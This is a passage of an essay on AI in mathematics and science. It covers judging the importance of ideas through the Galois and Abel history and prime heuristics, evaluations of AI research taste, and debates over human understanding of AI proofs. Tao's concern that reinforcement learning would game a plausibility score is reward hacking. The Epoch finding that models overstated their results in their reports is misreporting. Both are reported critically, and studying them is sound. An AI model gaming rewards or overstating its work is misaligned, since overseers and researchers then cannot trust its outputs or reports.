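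Later use is a more serious obstacle because nobody can observe it in advance, but people can forecast it. Scientists choose what to work on long before they know how it will turn out, and a judge who does somewhat better than chance is useful. Tao suggested to Patel that real progress might be detectable in data such as citations or mentions at conferences. He recalled a study that estimated how often scientists read the papers they cite by tracking how often they copied one another's typing errors in references.

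A model could train on old papers whose later influence is now known. It would have millions of ordinary papers to learn from, even if science has had only a hundred or so great turning points. But citations measure adoption, and scientists adopt some ideas because they are fashionable. A model trained on citations when deep learning was a niche subject would probably have advised against working on it.

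### Abel, Galois and the quintic equation

In *AI and the future of math*, the June interview with Grant Sanderson, Patel used a problem in algebra to argue that judging a concept can take a century. Students learn a formula for quadratic equations at school. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found formulas for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴, using only arithmetic and roots (square roots, cube roots and so on). Nobody could find one for the quintic, whose highest power is x⁵.

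Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why the earlier formulas worked. Suppose the four solutions of an x⁴ equation are a, b, c and d. There are 24 ways to rearrange the letters, but ab + cd takes only three values. If the solutions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values are 14, 11 and 10. These three values solve an x³ equation, which one can write down without knowing a, b, c or d, so Lagrange could reduce the x⁴ equation to an easier one. To do the same for an x⁵ equation, he needed an expression in five letters that took only three or four values under all 120 rearrangements, but no such expression exists.

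The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel, not Lagrange, proved in 1824 that the quintic has no formula. Évariste Galois, a French teenager, then found a rule for deciding whether the solutions of any particular equation can be written with roots. In modern terms, each equation has a group, which is the set of rearrangements of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. The test is whether the group can be shrunk in steps until only one rearrangement is left. Each step must divide the group's size by a prime number, and the smaller group must fit inside the larger one in a particular way. Each step corresponds to taking a root.

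| Equation | Sizes of the groups | Can roots express the solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| General x⁴ equation | 24, 12, 4, 2, 1 | Yes |
| x⁵ − 2 = 0 | 20, 10, 5, 1 | Yes |
| x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 | 120, 60, then no further step | No |

So Abel had already settled the question of a general formula. As Sanderson told Patel, even saying what problem Galois solved is tricky, because he did not use his theory to show that a specific quintic was unsolvable. His papers were also hard to follow, and his proof was incomplete. The French Academy rejected his main paper in 1831, and he died after a duel the next year, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846, and Camille Jordan turned it into something like modern group theory in an 1870 book. In the 1960s, Murray Gell-Mann used groups to classify subatomic particles and propose that many of them contain quarks.

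If Lean had existed in 1831, it would have favoured Abel. His proof needed only small repairs, while Galois's would have failed the check. A model rewarded for complete proofs would have learned to write papers like Abel's, although Galois's turned out to be more fruitful. (Abel's influence was far from negligible. Mathematicians named a whole class of groups after him.)

The length of the loop depends on which events one chooses as its start and end, as it does with parallax. Sanderson's hundred years run from Lagrange to Jordan, while Patel meant the longer wait for uses in physics and cryptography. But Galois's paper went unpublished for fifteen of those hundred years after the Academy rejected it, and Liouville recognised its value without an application to guide him. He could see that the theory covered equations of every degree and explained why the formulas stop at x⁴. A good reader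 could therefore judge part of its importance from the work itself, though the Academy's readers had failed to.

Sanderson wondered whether a training reward could capture this by favouring ideas that explain a lot with few concepts. He mentioned Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No program can calculate this length in every case, but one could use a rougher substitute, such as how much a new definition shortens the proofs already in Lean's library. The group concept would have scored well by 1870, but in 1831 there were few proofs for it to shorten, so its score would have depended on work others had yet to do.

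Proofs tend to get the credit even when the concept was the harder part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state exactly and to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

### A language for plausible ideas

Lean made proofs easy to check by giving mathematicians a precise language for them. Tao told Patel that he would like a semi-formal language for what comes before a proof, such as strategies and reasons to believe a conjecture. He called this more of a wish than a plan. His example was the prime numbers. As a young man, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and noticed that they thin out in a regular way. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Gauss could not prove this, but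 later mathematicians did.

The pattern suggests treating each number x as if it were prime at random with probability 1/ln x. The numbers x and x + 2 should then both be prime with probability of about 1/(ln x)². To predict the number of these "twin" pairs, mathematicians multiply this probability by 1.32, mainly because primes above 2 are all odd, and add up the results over all x.

| Range | Actual twin pairs | Prediction |
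|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | 8,169 | 8,248 |
| Up to 100 million | 440,312 | 440,368 |
| Up to 1 billion | 3,424,506 | 3,425,308 |

Tao said mathematicians are "absolutely convinced" that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody had proved it when he spoke. Their confidence comes from a model that has matched every result they could prove. Lean cannot express that kind of support.

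Probability theory has a rule for this, which Tao mentioned, but it needs a starting point. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the idea is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change someone's odds, but not what odds they should start with. If a conjecture passes ten independent tests, each of which a false conjecture would pass half the time, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who began with even odds would then be almost certain the conjecture is true, while someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against would be undecided.

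The tests can also mislead. Gauss had a more accurate formula for the number of primes, and it gives a slightly high answer for every large number anyone has checked. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the formula sometimes gives an answer that is too low, though this probably first happens near 10³¹⁶, far beyond any direct count.

Tao also worried about deliberate exploitation of a plausibility score. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes, so any weakness in the score would teach models to produce conjectures that merely look plausible. He suggested starting with simple AIs, letting them develop their own strategies for arithmetic problems, and studying which ones worked. This would also give researchers many small histories of discovery to compare, instead of only the human one.

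### Whether assessment is now the bottleneck

Some data now support Tao's claim that checking has replaced ideas as the bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and surveyed scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Of the 637 surveyed, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and 25 per cent that it had shrunk.

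These findings are scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who ran the study work for Google. But the result is what we would expect if AI helps more with proposing ideas than with testing them. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has been less help in the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) quotes Codreanu as saying that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at".

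A backlog of untested hypotheses comes mainly from a limited capacity to check whether they are correct, but it also makes good judgment about which ones to test more valuable. Suppose one hypothesis in twenty is both true and important, and a laboratory can test ten a year. If it chooses at random, it will make one important discovery every two years on average. Someone who could double the proportion of true and important ones among those it tests would help as much as a second laboratory.

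The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has a problem closer to the one Tao described. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced that from 1 October each person could submit only two papers a month. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, or more than 1,300 a day across all subjects. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", which may matter little even if every line is correct. arXiv called the cap a stopgap. The cap affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers a month, and it treats great and trivial papers alike. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

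Some of the extra work is duplication. In *The End of Mathematics*, the Toronto mathematician Litt (2026) notes that three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture at almost the same time, and at least two of them had used AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reproduced each other's results. Litt concludes that the models and the people using them seem to be solving the same problems. This makes poor use of AI's ability to work on a million problems at once, and better proof checking would not change that.

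### Whether AI can learn to judge

Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy's forecast that human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions. Scientists already share some of this work with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a research direction, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they usually brought their own and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The study, which comes from OpenAI, does not assess whether the model's advice was good.

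*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They scored each idea for novelty, feasibility, how likely it was to be true and whether they would want to adopt it. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. But a fairly small model trained on those ratings beat the leading models by up to 27 per cent and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

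This is evidence against the strongest version of Tao's argument. Nobody had to define good taste, because people's ratings served as the reward. However, the model learned the taste of working scientists, and the same study found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own and value probability over novelty. A model trained on thousands of ratings from the Academy that rejected Galois would have matched the Academy's reviewers more closely, but it would have been no more likely to accept his paper.

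Another way to test a model's judgment is to have the model act on it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill could not explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a model from three months earlier would only just have beaten the best expert attempts.

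This result is striking because many people would have considered choosing the next experiment a matter of taste. But the model gets quick feedback within the task, and can use each experiment's outcome to choose the next one, much as Kepler used the size of one error to choose his next curve for Mars. Liouville had no such feedback when he decided that Galois's papers were worth publishing.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked for something closer to a new idea by challenging two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

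The models in Epoch's test had a measurable goal, so the lack of a reliable score cannot explain their failure. They could test a method quickly but did not find one good enough. Their reports also overstated what they had achieved, which is a failure to judge correctness as well as importance. TasteVal and Epoch tested different models on different tasks, so the results do not conflict. Choosing well among possible experiments may be easier than thinking of a method worth testing. If so, a model could be better than any expert at choosing experiments for some time before it catches up with experts at thinking of methods.

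### Whether people have to understand the results

In March Tao was fairly relaxed about the prospect of an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He told Patel that once a proof exists in Lean, people can study each step separately, remove unnecessary parts and have other AIs rewrite it. By July he was urging mathematicians to examine their field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

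By September, Tao was more worried. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields Medalists. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the field. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. AI companies can now produce a solution without new methods or the discussion and simplification that used to follow.

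Tao developed this in his October lecture *Math 2.0*. He argued that counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure understanding when proofs were scarce, but has become misleading now that they are abundant. He hopes mathematicians will instead use AI to support understanding and to run experiments on a scale that was never practical before. In a November talk at Harvard, reported in FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, he gave the example of trying one method on a thousand problems to see how often it works. Such experiments would begin to provide the data about strategies that his semi-formal language would need.

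The mathematician Henry Cohn makes the fullest case for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), where he argues that people cannot separate useful answers from the understanding behind them. When people outside mathematics ask a question, it is usually not the one whose answer would help most, and finding the better question takes people who understand both the mathematics and its use. No one can gain deep understanding just by reading a finished solution, and a discovery becomes part of human knowledge only after a community has put a great deal of work into it.

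Cohn spent years trying to solve the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's sphere-packing problem. Maryna Viazovska solved it in 2016, and Cohn was glad, because her ideas opened up work he could join. Within days, she, Cohn and three colleagues had used her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions. He finds current AI proofs much less helpful. They may contain important new ideas, but they are often so cryptic and badly motivated that they are miserable to read. Cohn thinks AI is creating what programmers call "technical debt" in mathematics, meaning work left for later by taking shortcuts now.

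Mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century listing all the finite "simple" groups, the ones that Galois's method cannot break down. Daniel Gorenstein announced the complete list in 1983, though filling one large gap took another two decades. Calegari writes that this success reduced interest in group theory because its famous problem was solved, even though rich questions remained. This loss of interest was a choice, and a burst of AI solutions could cause the same loss in other fields if mathematicians treat those fields as finished.

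Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that universities give original, well-motivated explanations the kind of credit they have traditionally given to new proofs. This might produce more of the work Cohn wants, though a committee would still have to decide which explanations are good.

Even if nearly all of this is right, the understanding may not have to be human. Cohn shows that somebody must know which questions to ask and how to extend an answer. If AI systems could do both, they might build on each other's results without waiting for people to understand them. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did this for a few days, using what other agents had found. Cohn's complaint that models explain badly may also soon be out of date. In June Sanderson told Patel that he had changed his mind about this and now expected AI to become better than most people at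 explaining mathematics.

Litt imagines how progress could stall anyway. In his story, which he says is not a prediction, AI becomes far better than people at mathematics while universities keep rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Mathematicians let models choose conjectures, prove them and write them up, and nobody reads the results. They also stop discussing unfinished work, because a rival could give the key idea to a model and publish first. Litt says several colleagues already refuse to discuss theirs. But most of the harm in this story comes from bad incentives. If AI systems could judge and extend one another's work, mathematics might keep advancing even as the human profession declined.

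In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) imagines an AI that designs a vast fusion power plant using principles no person has thought of. A theorem about the plant's safety would apply only to a mathematical model of it, so someone would have to judge whether the model matched reality. Sahai wants communities of people to understand the design before anyone builds it, and thinks this will take many more mathematicians.

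He concedes that one could leave those judgments to AI too, and calls that "a serious position". He replies that people would then live with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understands, and that human agency matters in itself. This is a claim about what people should value, and it would still apply if AI made discoveries faster without people. Cohn's argument is partly about what works, so better AI could weaken it. Astronomers could look up Mars in the *Rudolphine Tables* without understanding ellipses, but Newton needed Kepler's laws in a form he could reason about. The example doesn't show that a person must do that kind of reasoning in the future.
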